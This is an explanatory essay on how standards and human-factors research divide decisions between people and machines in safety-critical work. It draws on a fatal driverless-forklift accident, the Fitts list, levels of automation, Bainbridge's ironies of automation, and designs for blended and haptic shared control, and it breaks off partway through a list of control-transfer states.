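# Who decides, human or machine, in safety-critical work, and what standards can settle

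## The question and the terms it needs

Safety-critical work is work in which a failure can kill people, injure them or cause serious damage. Examples include flying an airliner, driving a car, steering a ship, running a chemical plant and dosing a patient. In all these fields machines now make some decisions and people make others, and some decisions pass between them within seconds. Engineers call the assignment of each task or decision to a person, a machine or both "function allocation". They write part of it down in standards, which are documents in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A standard can set the strength of a guard rail, but it is less clear whether it can also settle who should decide and who is accountable when a decision goes wrong.

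### A driverless forklift and a strip of plastic

On 9 December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died in the warehouse of a water-bottling plant in Washington State. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a short narrative in the online safety library eLCOSH, describes what investigators from the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme think happened. Their account is based on preliminary data and is not a final finding of cause.

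The plant moved its pallets with driverless forklifts, which navigated by laser and by reflectors placed around the building. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstacle in its path, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until someone removed the obstacle. The manufacturer's manual required workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing it, which kept the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. If a worker skipped the emergency stop, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

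Other employees told the investigators that the obstacle setting off the alarms was often only a strip of plastic wrap that had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks. The investigators believe that the man bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him, and pulled a strip free without first pressing the emergency stop. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. A colleague found him slumped over the truck, saw it start to move again, and hit the emergency stop.

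When the sensor field was clear, the truck's control program decided that the truck could move. Anyone who could reach the stop button or rope pull on either side of the truck could overrule it. If nobody acted, the truck moved by default once the path was clear. Engineers call what a system does when the machine cannot continue or the person does not respond its "fallback". This truck had a sensible fallback for an obstacle, which was to stop and call a human, but none for a human who carried out only half of the procedure.

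It is least clear who is responsible for the death. Washington's rules require employers to keep workers out from under the raised parts of such trucks. The manual left it to the worker to use the emergency stop, and a sticker on the truck warned against standing under the forks. Someone at the manufacturer had also chosen a design that restarts by itself. The investigators addressed their recommendations to employers and did not assign blame.

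Nobody knows how common such cases are. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that US injury records lack a standard code for robot-related injuries and seldom show how they happened. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the US workplace safety agency's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures to legs and feet. The total is small, but because the records are so incomplete, it is a minimum and can't serve as a rate.

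*Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025. Many of these robots work in restricted areas, while a newer type moves through spaces it shares with staff. The article also describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase in non-severe injuries. Greenwood worries that robots can "dictate the pace of work". Setting the pace is also a decision, but it's easy to miss because there is no single moment when someone could overrule it.

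### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

People tend to run four things together when they ask who was "in charge" of a machine.

- **Ability** means having what the task takes: the skill to perceive, choose and act, and also the time, the tools and the information.
- **Authority** is the right to decide or to overrule. A person may have the right to operate the machine, or the further right to change who or what operates it.
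- **Control** is actual influence on events. It normally runs as a loop of perceiving the situation, selecting an action, carrying it out and perceiving the result.
- **Responsibility** is a duty beforehand and accountability afterwards.

A simple rule connects them. Nobody should carry responsibility for more of a task than they have authority over, and nobody should have authority over more than they are able to handle:

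responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. Around 2010, builders of prototype automated cars gave the car the right to take over in emergencies that the driver was too slow to handle. They still let the driver override the car, because the law then required it. In those emergencies, the driver's authority exceeded the driver's ability.

The man under the forks had all the authority he needed to stop the truck before he reached in, because the manufacturer's procedure required him to do so. His ability is more doubtful. He could reach the button, but he also had to know that the truck would restart if he didn't press it. After the accident, according to eLCOSH, the company trained its employees to press the emergency stop first and gave them a long-handled tool for cutting the plastic away. The training raises doubts about how well the step had been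 taught before, though it does not prove that he had never heard of it.

Once the plastic came free, the truck was in control, and he could not easily reach a button while kneeling under its descending forks. Yet the procedure still left him responsible for his own safety, because the truck stayed still only if he had taken the right step earlier. A person comes to hold responsibility without control when someone else designs a system whose safe state depends on that person's action, and the system then acts once the person can no longer intervene.

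The worker pulled the strip as part of cleaning, but the truck's control logic treated this as permission to move. He had unintentionally carried out a handover, a transfer of control between person and machine. Schoonover and colleagues describe a related accident with a remote-controlled demolition machine. The operator was shifting its power cable when the controller at his waist knocked against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. He had the authority to move the machine, and his controller gave the command, but he had not decided to move it.

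The human and the machine may also each act as though the other were in control, so that neither is. In a moving vehicle this is usually worse than both steering at once, because a driver can end that conflict by taking over, while a car that nobody steers may crash. Levels of automation, which are scales that grade how much of a task the machine performs, describe how control is divided but do not specify who is responsible.

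### The IEC's white paper of 2020

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology, released the white paper *Safety in the future* on 9 November 2020. Kazuhiko Tsutsumi of Mitsubishi Electric directed the project team, and Coen van Gulijk of the Dutch research organisation TNO was the lead partner. The paper calls for a large standardisation effort on decisions that involve machines and humans. Its abstract, which AI Standards Hub reproduces under the same title, counts such decision-making among "the most pressing challenges".

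The white paper centres on what the team calls the tripartite system for safety, in which humans, machines and the environment work together to keep people from harm. Factories have traditionally kept robots in cages and workers outside them, and the team wants safety goals to move from this separation to cooperation. According to IDEC, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, an older system has two states and stops if it cannot confirm that conditions are safe, while a collaborative system would combine information about the human, the machine and the surroundings.

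The forklift in Washington shows a gap in the older approach. It registered whether something was in its path but had no information about a man outside its sensor field. A third source of information, about where people were, might have kept the forks up. A stricter two-state rule, requiring the truck to wait for a manual reset after every alarm, would probably have done so too. The case therefore supports better information but doesn't show that the older approach had reached its limit. The IEC has since developed the tripartite idea into advice for standards writers in its *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026).

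One notable recommendation is that standards bodies should consider that humans "may not be the smartest component" of a collaborative system, and should rethink the human's place in it. KAN's *White Paper*, a summary by the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standards work, repeats this nearly word for word. The remark is about ability. If it is true of a task, the rule above gives a reason to limit the human's authority over that task, but it does not show who should carry the responsibility. A forklift cannot owe a duty or pay compensation, so the responsibility has to rest with people or organisations: the maker, the employer, the operator.

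The reasoning behind the recommendation is loose. The team cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 2.78 million workers die each year from occupational accidents and work-related diseases. Because that figure includes diseases, it is little use as evidence about machines. The team also argues that humans play a major role in causing accidents and that safety work must therefore focus on human behaviour. But it counts errors in design and planning as human too. That puts the engineer who chose the automatic restart in the same category as the man who pulled the plastic, so "human error" is no longer a reason to give the decision to the machine.

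Two of the team's other proposals are easier to accept. Safety managers have long counted past incidents, and the team would add "leading" indicators, meant to warn of incidents beforehand. The frequent alarms at the bottling plant would have been a good leading indicator. The team also wants standards committees to draw on psychology, sociology and the study of human behaviour alongside engineering.

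### Hazard, risk and the order of reducing it

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, gives standards writers a common vocabulary for danger. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the guide and confirmed this edition after a review in July 2025. They wrote it for committees that draft standards, but designers and regulators also use its principles.

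Harm, in this vocabulary, is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a raised fork. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the bottling plant, the severity was extreme. The plastic strips kept exposure high, the automatic restart made a hazardous event likely whenever someone skipped a step, and a man under the forks had little chance of escape.

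ISO/IEC then define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC list several things that help to determine it, including the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the product's suitability for its purpose, and cost. They want the level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. They also advise against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds no information, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may take "safety" to mean there is no risk. This definition of safety includes a value judgement. An engineer can estimate how often a truck will injure someone but cannot determine by measurement what injury rate is acceptable.

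On the means of reducing risk the guide is much firmer. Its order of priority is:

1. inherently safe design, which removes hazards or reduces risks by changing the product or the way it operates;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for users.

ISO/IEC rank the measures in this order because protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. Information must not replace the other measures. The guide bases the ranking on experience and cites no data, but the forklift case supports it. The truck's obstacle sensors, a protective device, left a gap under the forks that was covered by a line in the manual and a sticker. A truck that waited for a manual reset after every obstacle would have dealt with the problem by design.

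Guide 51 makes it difficult for the maker to reply that the worker misused the truck. Drafters have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A worker who clears the same harmless plastic again and again will at some point just reach in. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk can create another, and something similar happened here. The automatic stop protected people in the truck's path, but it also regularly gave somebody a reason to go near the forks.

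The ranking is relevant to who should decide, although ISO/IEC do not put it in those terms. It gives low priority to any protection that works only if a person does the right thing at the right time. People still have a role, because the guide includes emergency stops as a complementary measure, and somebody has to press an emergency stop like the one on the forklift.

### Standards, harmonised standards and regulations

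ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and the IEC is a worldwide federation of national electrotechnical committees. Experts from the member countries draft the standards in technical committees. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) do similar work for Europe. The international and European bodies often handle the same text. For IEC 62061, a standard on the safety-related control systems of machines, IEC (2020) invited CENELEC's members to vote on the draft in parallel with its own national committees. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, does not certify that products conform to them, and disclaims liability for injury or damage that results from their use.

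A regulation, by contrast, is law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery sold or put into service in the Union. It doesn't cover aircraft, ships or most road vehicles, which have their own rules. Among its requirements, according to HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, is that autonomous mobile machinery must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely. The manufacturer still has to work out what information to send, how quickly, and what the supervisor can do with it.

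Harmonised standards are meant to supply this kind of detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI writes at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, a manufacturer who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may still prove conformity another way, so the standard remains voluntary, at least formally.

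Whether a harmonised standard exists matters a good deal in practice. The European Union lists categories of machinery that present a serious inherent risk, and an outside body must help assess machinery in the stricter part of that list. One ground for placing a category in that part is that no harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.

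## Theories of who should decide

A committee drafting requirements for a machine has to leave some decisions with people and give others to the machine, and it needs a reason for each choice. The oldest method still in use is to compare the abilities of people and machines and give each the tasks they do better. Psychologists and engineers have argued about this method for 75 years, mostly over what it leaves out.

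### What people and machines each do better

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board was planning a new air traffic control system and paid for a study of the human side of it. Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University reported the following March. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four systems that the board might build. One would run without human operators. In another, people would watch automatic equipment and take over in an emergency. In a third, people would perform only certain critical functions and machines would do the rest. In the fourth, people would still make most of the decisions, with better displays and computers to help them.

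To help choose among these, the group compared people with the machines of the time. Engineers now call this comparison the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
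| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including computation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Some entries were based on measurements. In one flight experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. The group described other statements as little better than informed opinion. They suspected that people cope with overload better than machines do, because human switchboard operators would probably have got some calls through when automatic telephone exchanges broke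 down, but they doubted that this was true in general.

The group also warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They put inductive reasoning on the human side because nobody had yet built a machine that could do it. Some entries have since begun to move to the other side. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) lists finding patterns in large datasets as a strength of AI, and understanding context, ethical reasoning and adapting to new situations as strengths of people. A standard that assigned tasks from a list like this would need regular revision.

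Besides presenting the list in the 1951 report, Fitts and his co-authors wrote that they thought people make poor monitors, since they grow bored and inattentive when little happens. An alarm would not solve the problem, because a controller alerted to an emergency also needs to know what the traffic was doing shortly before it. The group therefore wanted people to have active, interesting tasks, and wanted engineers to consider machines that monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. They cited the railways, where people had long kept traffic moving while automatic equipment did most of the work of preventing collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to dispute the claim about monitoring and thought research could settle it.

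Fitts and colleagues also proposed that, other things being equal, decisions should be made by the best-informed person, close to where the information arises. A pilot knows about ice on the wings and the fuel remaining, while a ground controller knows about traffic over a wide area. They were writing about dividing work between people, but the principle extends easily to machines. The driverless forklift in Washington State could time its own restart precisely, but that was no reason to let it decide whether to restart, because it could not detect the man under its forks.

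### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list sorts whole tasks into two columns, but many machines do only part of a task. Engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted robot arms to work at depths that were dangerous for divers. On one experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach the computer to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If it detected resistance, it returned and turned the nut again. The operator could then run the whole sequence by pressing a button, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Removing a nut this way would be hard to place in either column.

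Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels for arrangements of this kind. Engineers mostly know it in the slightly different wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
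2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
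10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety because it changes what happens when the person does not respond, whether they are distracted, asleep or on the phone. At level 5 the machine waits, and at level 6 it goes ahead. Which level is safer depends on the task. If a chemical reactor is overheating, a machine that waits for approval may wait too long, but a forklift that waits only blocks an aisle.

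Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can then be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. The forklift was highly automated at all four. A manual reset would have lowered the level of automation only for the decision to move, to about level 5. An engineer could not describe that change properly with a single number for the whole truck.

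"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" chooses a level of automation for each stage of a task by first considering the effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to rely on the machine too readily, and skills. It then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a bad decision would be. For air traffic control, it favours extensive automation in gathering and analysing information, but recommends that the computer do no more than suggest an option when decisions are high-risk.

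Some experimental evidence supports treating the stages separately. In simulated air traffic tasks, people adapted better when control of information gathering or action shifted back and forth between human and machine than when control of analysis and decisions did. Researchers who study large plants are less convinced, because they find that predictions from models of levels often fail to match what operators do in complex systems. Other critics object that the ten-level scale implies that more automation means less human control, when a good design may increase both. An autofocus camera, for example, leaves the photographer freer to choose the picture.

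The scale is therefore more useful for describing a design than for choosing one. A standards committee can write "level 5 for decisions, level 7 for actions" and engineers will know roughly what to build. But the committee still needs evidence about the people and the machine to justify those numbers.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a problem that affects any method of allocation. She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Her reasoning starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to automate as much of their work as possible.

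The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These may have little in common and may not add up to a sensible job. The operator also has to watch the automatic equipment and take over if it fails.

Operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they handle the unusual cases and need more skill than they did before automation. But skill at the controls depends on regular practice, and the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may no longer be skilled at the controls. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. The first generation of monitors at least learned to do the job by hand, but their successors may never do so.

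The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. An operator who has been controlling the plant already has that picture in memory, but one who has only been watching has to build it under pressure. Process operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, Bainbridge noted, but an emergency doesn't allow time for this.

Watching for trouble is hard, because people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the designer installed a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person has no good way to check its decisions.

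As automation improves, people have to step in less often, but the owner may have to spend more on training those who do. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Such a job does not satisfy the rule that links responsibility, authority and ability, because the operator keeps the authority to intervene but gradually loses the ability to do it.

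Bainbridge's paper is an argument without an experiment, and it relies on claims about attention and skill that others have to measure. How fast skills fade and how long people take to regain control vary considerably between tasks. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers found that laughable, giving them practice on a simulator. She did not conclude that plants should automate less.

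In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticize dividing tasks according to a list of what humans and machines each do better. This method assumes substitution, meaning that a machine can take over a task without changing anything around it. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a count of who does what misses its real effects. They think the more pressing question about humans and machines is "How do we make them get along together?"

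An example in the 1951 report supports them, although it concerns a display and not an automatic machine. Control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, which changed the work without reassigning any task between human and machine. In most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing, and so could help with less of the work and received little training on the job. The aviation authority might have to set up special schools to train controllers.

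The same example also helps the list's defenders, who point out that Fitts and his co-authors anticipated the later ironies. They warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose skill in manual flying and then need special training for emergencies. The defenders judge the list by the criteria used for scientific theories, including plausibility, simplicity and how widely it applies. They consider it an adequate approximation that captures the most important regularity in automation.

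Both sides have a point, since they are judging the list for different uses. It is a good first approximation, since machines are better at adding up ten thousand numbers and for decades only people could improvise. It is a poor way to design a job, because it compares abilities before the change, and the change alters them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) presents variation in how people work as an asset, although designers often treat it as a defect to control through training, procedures and automation. The paper argues that few of those measures would work without it. An operator who departs from the procedure may be making an error or may be making up for a gap in the procedure, and a list of abilities can't show which.

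### A rule that depends on time

None of the methods so far gives much weight to how long there is to decide. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that either a person or a machine could take a certain decision, and that it must come within t seconds. Let F(t) be the probability that the person responds within that time, and e the probability that the response is wrong. The person succeeds by responding both in time and correctly, which happens with probability F(t)(1 − e). So the person fails with probability

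1 − F(t)(1 − e).

If the machine fails with probability m, and all failures cost the same, the decision should go to whichever fails less. Here is an invented example in which the machine fails 8% of the time and 5% of the person's responses are wrong:

| Time available | F(t) | Person fails | Machine fails | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.90 | 14.5% | 8% | the machine |
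| 60 seconds | 0.999 | about 5.1% | 8% | the person |

The person and the machine have the same abilities in both rows, and only the time available differs. If an engineer wrote "people are better at this decision" into a standard, the statement would be true when 60 seconds are available but false when only five are.

The person and the machine are equally good when F(t) = (1 − m)/(1 − e), which in this example is 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. A designer therefore needs to know how long it takes for 97 people in 100 to respond. The average response time is little help, because it doesn't show how long the slowest few take. If the person's responses are wrong more often than the machine fails, extra time never makes the person the better choice.

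The choice need not be all or nothing, either. Suppose the person has five seconds to respond, and the machine acts only if the person doesn't. The pair then fails when the person responds wrongly, or when the person is silent and the machine fails:

F(t)e + (1 − F(t))m = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 5.3%.

That beats the person alone (14.5%) and the machine alone (8%). It assumes that the machine still has time to act at the end of the five seconds, and that the cases in which people are slow are no harder than usual for the machine. Both assumptions could easily be false, but engineers can at least test them.

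The rule treats failures by the machine and the person as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the machine fails by stopping safely, and its failures do half as much harm as the person's, its 8% counts as only 4% and it should decide even at 60 seconds. The rule also treats e as fixed, though hurried people may make more mistakes.

A single failure rate for the machine can also mislead. Suppose that 5% of cases lie outside the conditions the machine was designed for and that it fails in all of them. An overall failure rate of 8% would then mean that it fails in only about 3% of ordinary cases. If someone or something can tell the two kinds of case apart in time, the machine should handle the ordinary ones and the person the strange ones, which is the division of labour that worried Bainbridge.

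In terms of the formula, her argument is that e rises if the machine makes all the routine decisions and the person loses practice. In the example, e has to rise only from 5% to 8% for the person to become the worse choice at any length of time. A company that measured its operators a few years after automating could conclude that the machine should make every decision, when automating had itself caused the operators' decline. The measurements would be accurate, but they could not show how well the operators would have performed with practice.

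Finally, some people hold that certain decisions should stay with a human whatever the error rates, a view often discussed as "meaningful human control". A committee can adopt or reject this view but cannot test it with the formula, because the view does not depend on the values of m or e.

### Power grids, railways and air traffic control

Mussi and colleagues examined how these questions arise in three kinds of network, working with grid operators (RTE and TenneT), railways (Deutsche Bahn and the Swiss federal railways) and NAV Portugal, which manages air traffic. They set out problems and proposals but report no trial comparing different ways of dividing decisions between human and machine. Their article is useful mainly for what the operators told them about their work.

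In power grid control, engineers calculate a "Last Time To Decide" for each possible action by subtracting the time the action needs from the deadline. If a line will overheat at 2.30 and rerouting the power takes ten minutes, the operator has until 2.20. The t in the rule above should therefore run to 2.20, not to the moment of harm. If nobody relieves the overload in time, an automatic device disconnects the line. This resembles the arrangement in which the machine acts only when the person has not, but here disconnecting the line protects it while putting more strain on the rest of the network, which must carry the power instead.

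Grid engineers now search for solutions largely by hand, using experience and simulations. They can change how parts of the grid connect, move generation from one plant to another, limit consumption or draw on batteries. The proposed AI assistant would recommend actions and learn from the engineers' responses, which puts it at about levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale. The number of possible actions grows with the size of the network, which complicates the simple rule. Giving engineers twenty minutes raises F(t), because they will almost certainly respond, but it does not necessarily make e small, because they may not find a good answer among so many.

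The railways are considering two arrangements for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, an AI system detects the problem, chooses a new schedule and puts it into effect, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. In the other, people and the AI both propose changes and check each other's proposals. In both, the signalling works independently of the rescheduling system, so a bad schedule can make trains late, but the signals are designed to keep it from causing a collision. Fitts and his co-authors praised the railways for this separation in 1951. It may be a better guide for standards than any list of abilities, because it matters less who makes a decision once a separate system has limited the harm a wrong one can do.

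In air traffic management, supervisors divide the airspace into sectors and merge or split them as traffic and staffing change. They can plan for some events, such as a military exercise, an hour or two ahead, but they have only minutes to respond when a controller falls ill. The AI system under discussion could recommend a new layout, apply one once a supervisor consents, or apply one on its own and leave the supervisor to revise it afterwards. By the earlier reasoning, the best of these arrangements could differ between the exercise and the illness, even though the same supervisor handles both.

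Mussi and colleagues stay fairly close to Fitts on the general principle. They would give AI the tasks that need speed and precision, and leave people the decisions that need judgement, ethical consideration and awareness of the situation. But they add that the tasks left to people must together form a role that makes sense and feels meaningful to the person doing it, which answers part of Dekker and Woods's complaint. They observe that current AI decision aids often increase monotonous monitoring. They suggest instead making the operator a "director" who instructs one or more AI systems, which then divide the detailed work among themselves.

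The director's role would keep people active, as the 1951 group wanted, but it might not preserve the skills they need in a breakdown. Someone who spends years telling an AI system to relieve congestion in one part of a network practises setting goals much more than choosing which lines to switch, which they may have to do if the system fails. Mussi and colleagues want these systems to be able to revert to manual control, and warn that people lose skills they do not use for long periods. An organization running such a system would have to provide for both, probably with the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended.

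## Ways to specify shared control and its transfer

A level of automation describes roughly how much the machine should do. A specification also has to define what happens when a person and the machine are both operating the controls, and what happens in the seconds when control passes from one to the other.

### Supervisory, traded and shared control

In supervisory control, a person sets the goal and watches while the machine makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. For example, a clinician might set a target blood pressure while a device adjusts the drug dose to reach it.

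In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. One simulated car at Delft University of Technology steered itself until the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres (N·m) of torque to the wheel, a light touch, and then left the steering entirely to the driver.

In shared control, the human and the machine act on the same task at the same time. In some powered wheelchairs, for example, the motors respond to a mix of the user's joystick input and commands from a program that avoids obstacles.

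A single device can combine these arrangements. The clinician supervises the drug device while it works, but if its sensor fails, she has to take over, which trades control from the device to her.

### Mixing two commands

The simplest way to share control is to average the two commands, which engineers call blending:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's, a is the human's share, between 0 and 1, and u is the command the vehicle carries out. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* describes a 2020 design that fixed a at 0.5, which the designers chose by rule of thumb. Other designs let a vary, for example with the machine's confidence in its route or with how reliable the operator has been. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) says blending is popular because it is simple, needs little computation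 and works well in practice.

It can still fail badly when both parties are right. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, with room to pass on either side. The person steers left (−1), the machine steers right (+1), and a is 0.5:

u = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

The vehicle drives straight into the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it.

Changing a is of limited help. With these two commands, u = 1 − 2a. If the vehicle needs a steering command of at least 0.6 in either direction to clear the obstacle, every value of a between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. Outside that range, one party is more or less steering alone. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this as a dilemma. Roughly equal shares are unsafe, a large machine share overrides a person who had chosen safely, and a large human share means the machine isn't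 assisting.

The problem also appears in tests. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports a search for situations in which a robot arm that blends human and machine input would fail. The search found collisions even when the human input was nearly perfect, because the two inputs sometimes directed the arm to opposite sides of an obstacle.

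Trautman proposes that the machine consider several safe routes, not only its top-ranked one, and take the one closest to what the person seems to want. In the example, it would go left, its second-ranked route. He proved that blending is the best policy when the person and the machine each have a single preferred route with some spread around it, but that in general it is not when either has several. He ran no experiments, so the paper does not test his alternative.

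The value of a is a poor measure of authority for a standard to use. A clause guaranteeing the human "at least half of the control" would permit the collision above. A better clause would require a check on u, the command that reaches the motors, because h and m would each pass a separate check.

Blending can also irritate the people it assists. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018), operators of a remote robot reported feeling in control but frustrated when they tried to reach the goal. The likely cause was a rule that gave the machine a larger share of control as the robot got closer but included no way to notify the operator of the change.

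### Forces in the steering wheel

David Abbink of Delft and his colleagues have studied haptic shared control, in which the machine acts through a motor on the steering wheel or stick, so the person feels its command as a force. The person's torque and the motor's torque add together to turn the wheel. Drivers can let the wheel move if they agree with the command, or hold it or push back if they disagree, without needing a switch.

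Some early results were encouraging. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% when steering by hand.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, in which the machine makes a mistake. In the Delft simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each driver had four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him.

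Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner with haptic shared control than with traded control, and their strongest push on the wheel was weaker. Their time to collision was also longer, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in reaction time needs some caution, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. They used the moment when the driver's torque began to oppose the machine's for haptic control, and the moment when authority passed to the driver for traded control. The difference in time to collision doesn't have this problem, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.03, one of eight such comparisons). George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university, and they knew the automation might steer them into a collision.

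When the driver and the machine both apply force to the steering wheel, their forces can cancel out, just as blended commands can. If the driver pushes left with 2 N·m and the machine pushes right with 2 N·m, the wheel stays where it is. The driver will feel the disagreement and can push harder, but that only works if the designer has limited the machine's torque to a level the weakest intended driver can overcome. Designers don't have to set such a limit. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which describes a system for teaching racing skills, includes a setting at which the motor counteracts whatever torque the driver applies, so the driver has no influence.

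A force also indicates a direction but not the reason for it. A driver who feels a pull to the left can't tell whether the machine has detected a motorcyclist on the right or has missed one on the left. Drivers in the Delft study complained afterwards of mismatched intentions and of a wheel that resisted them, but liked subtle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go.

Designers also cannot rely on drivers to report whether they have enough control. George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they had expected.

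### Transfer as a set of states

Traded control needs rules for changing over, and the simulator's were very simple. A torque above 0.2 N·m gave the driver control, and the machine gradually took it back once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Because the driver didn't have to do anything to return control, a driver who relaxed for a moment between two overtakings gave up the steering without deciding to. The researchers deliberately kept this version basic, without warnings or takeover requests, and a product would need more than it provided.

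One way to write the rules is as a list of states, and four states cover most cases. For each state, the list specifies what must be true before the system enters it, who may start the change, how long it may last, what confirmation it requires, and what happens if the person does not respond.

**Machine in control.** The system should enter this state only inside its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work. Normally only the person may start this state, by a deliberate action that the machine acknowledges. The state can continue for as long as those conditions last. If the person does not complete the confirmation, they keep control.

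**Transfer requested.** The machine enters this state when it predicts that it will soon be unable to continue. It keeps control while it waits for the person to confirm, so the time limit must be shorter than the time it can keep operating. The person confirms with an action they would not take by accident, such as gripping the wheel and pressing a button. If they do not confirm in time, the fallback begins. Rules for automated cars and ships set numerical values for some of these limits.

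**Person in control.** The system enters this state once the person has confirmed and the machine has released control. The person should be able to start this change at any time. This state has no time limit. If the person stops responding, some systems can only sound an alarm, while others can switch to the fallback.

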